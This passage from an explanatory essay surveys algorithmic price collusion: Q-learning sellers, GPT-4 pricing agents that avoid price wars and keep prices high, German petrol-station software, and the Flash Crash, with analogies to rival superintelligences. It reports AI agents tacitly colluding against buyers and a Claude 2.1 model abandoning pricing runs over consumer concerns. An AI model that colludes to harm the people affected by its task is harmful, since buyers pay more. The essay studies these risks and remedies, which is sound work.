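| 6 | $1.78 | $1.78 | $32.3 | $32.3 | 83 |

By cutting its price, A takes customers from B in round 1 and earns about $3 more than usual. B then cuts its own price, and both earn less until prices recover. Over rounds 1 to 5, A earns about $148, but it would have earned about $162 by leaving its price alone. A therefore has a selfish reason to keep its price high, just as players in a repeated game have a reason to keep a weapons ban.

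Customers would be better off if the price war continued. In round 2, ten more of them can afford the product than in round 0, and every buyer pays 24 cents less.

### Programs that learned by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues did not give their programs this strategy. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each program could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the pair of prices set in the last round. For each of the 225 possible pairs, its table estimated the long-run profit from setting each of the 15 prices next. At first the program chose prices at random, and after each round it updated the estimate for the choice it had just made. Over time it experimented less and chose the price with the highest estimate more often.

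Calvano and colleagues measured the result on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit of a single owner:

(profit − competitive profit) / (single owner's profit − competitive profit)

A and B score about 0.87 when both charge $1.78. In 1,000 sessions with two sellers, the average score was 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have learned badly. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a round and watched how the other responded. It started a price war, which made the cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. When the researchers made the programs give much less weight to future profits, the average score dropped to 0.16. Programs with no memory, which could not punish a price cut, also set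 almost competitive prices.

None of the programs punished a price cut forever. While experimenting, each would eventually cut its price by accident, and permanent retaliation would have trapped them both in a price war. Superintelligences that sometimes made mistakes would have the same reason to forgive, provided they survived the first mistake.

The programs' cooperation was also specific to the partners they had trained with. When the researchers paired trained programs with strangers, the average score fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then rose again in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken, which was typically hundreds of thousands of rounds. At a few minutes per round, the original learning would take several years, and a company might not wait that long.

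### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in the same kind of market. They told each agent to maximise its user's long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was a machine. The agents could not message each other, but each could leave itself notes about its plans.

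The researchers compared two sets of instructions that differed in only a few phrases. The first included the line "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged riskier experiments and stated that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level in both cases, but the first version usually produced much higher prices, and profits close to a monopolist's. The agents given the first version knew that lower prices increase sales, since they said so in all 20 trials when asked, so the wording seems to have changed which considerations they acted on.

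The pricing agents' notes suggest how this worked. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set its price about 4 cents higher on average, in a market where the product cost $1 to make. A plan to undercut the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount.

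This is a small version of the argument about superintelligences. A price war would hurt both sellers, so their algorithms avoid undercutting each other, but this restraint harms buyers by keeping prices high.

The problem persisted with a newer model. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices. The average price was $1.79. Profits were about 0.43 on Calvano and colleagues' scale, which is lower than that price suggests but still well above the competitive level.

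In a preliminary test with only one seller, the model Claude 2.1 abandoned two of its three runs, and in one refusal it objected that its advice might take advantage of consumers. This objection looks more like concern for outsiders than anything the other models did. But the refusals made the model useless for the job. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 for the main experiment because it was the best at finding the most profitable price, and a company choosing pricing software would probably use the same criterion.

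### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how it affected margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices. There was no public list of stations using the software, so the researchers looked for sudden shifts in behaviour, such as more price changes per day and faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two such shifts occurred within four weeks.

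The 2021 version by Assad and colleagues gives these results for areas with one or two stations:

| Local market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | About 38 per cent higher |

If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations with no competitors should have gained too. Where both competing stations adopted it, margins rose by about 3.2 cents per litre, or €1.60 for a 50-litre tank. The increase began about a year after adoption, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. These stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise.

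Estimates of the size of the effect vary, but in every version of the study margins rose only when all the local rivals used the software. In the first version, by Assad and colleagues in 2020, margins rose 28 per cent where both stations adopted it. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, gave almost 40 per cent for markets with two or three stations where all of them adopted it.

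The programs may not have learned to cooperate independently. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If two rivals buy the same program, it might coordinate their prices in ways that separate programs would not. Clark and Ershov could not observe which software each station used, and they knew of no direct evidence that any supplier or petrol brand had broken competition law. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) goes somewhat too far when it concludes that the results "strongly suggest" the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude.

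Since 2013, Germany has required petrol stations to report price changes in real time so that drivers can find low prices. But the same data let a station see immediately when a rival undercuts it. Monitoring each other helps rivals keep their agreements, and whether that is good for everyone else depends on what they have agreed.

### The Flash Crash

Automated sellers do not always find a pricing rule that works even for themselves. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) lists inefficient price cycles and chaotic prices as other possible outcomes. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon pushed the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million. The first program repeatedly set its price about 27 per cent above the second's, and the second set its price just below the first's, so both prices kept rising.

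The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 did more damage. According to a report by American regulators, a fund company's program began selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, which are contracts whose value follows the stock market. The program sold faster when trading increased, regardless of the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth with each other. The extra trading made the fund company's program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

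As prices fell, many other automated traders withdrew to protect themselves, and together their withdrawals left the market with almost no buyers. The exchange then halted trading in the futures for five seconds, after which their price stopped falling and soon began to recover. Individual shares kept falling, and a minute or two after the halt, shares in some large companies briefly sold for a cent. Most share prices were back near their earlier levels within about 20 minutes.

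The traders all needed a working market but had no rule among themselves to keep it working when prices fell. The exchange had a rule that helped, which let it halt trading in the futures for everyone. Rival superintelligences would have no such authority over them unless they had created one beforehand.

The petrol stations seem to have had the opposite problem, a rule that benefited them at their customers' expense. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* distinguishes the two failures in its electricity grid scenario, where trading programs can make prices swing by copying one another or keep them high through tacit collusion.

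Drivers are better off if petrol stations fail to cooperate, because a price war makes petrol cheaper. But ordinary investors would have been better off if the fast traders had cooperated, because their savings depended on the same market. Humans would similarly gain from a rule that prevented a nuclear war between superintelligences, but they might lose from a rule that stopped superintelligences from competing to offer them better terms.

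### What still protects buyers

The sellers in these markets need their customers. In the example, a single owner would stop raising the price at $1.92, because 27 of the 100 customers buy nothing at that price and a higher price would lose too many of the rest. A superintelligence that wanted nothing from humans would not have this reason to stop.

Differences between sellers can also help buyers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the impatient one gains more from undercutting. In the earlier table, A would profit from its price cut if it gave each round less than about a third of the previous round's weight. But language models may not behave this way. When Fish and colleagues told both agents to prefer earlier profits, average prices barely changed, and the agents mentioned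 price wars more often.

Buyers could use their own AI agents, but these might be easy to exploit. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited biases in the buyers' agents. Superintelligences might exploit a weaker AI that protects a human in the same way.

Clark and Ershov explain that competition authorities usually look for communication between rivals, so programs that reach high prices without communicating would not break the law in most countries. A case is easier to bring when rivals share a program. In 2022 and 2023, tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, an American company, alleging that its software for setting rents let landlords coordinate.

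Regulators have also warned companies not to blame their software. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities can demand a pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which they cannot do with a human manager. Clark and Ershov suggest running such tests before companies use the software, and flagging any program that punishes price cuts to keep prices high.

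These remedies work because the programs have simple goals, run on computers that humans control, and cannot prevent humans from shutting them down. The stakes are also low enough for regulators to learn from their mistakes. A price war reduces sellers' profits, and drivers who overpaid for petrol can be compensated years later.
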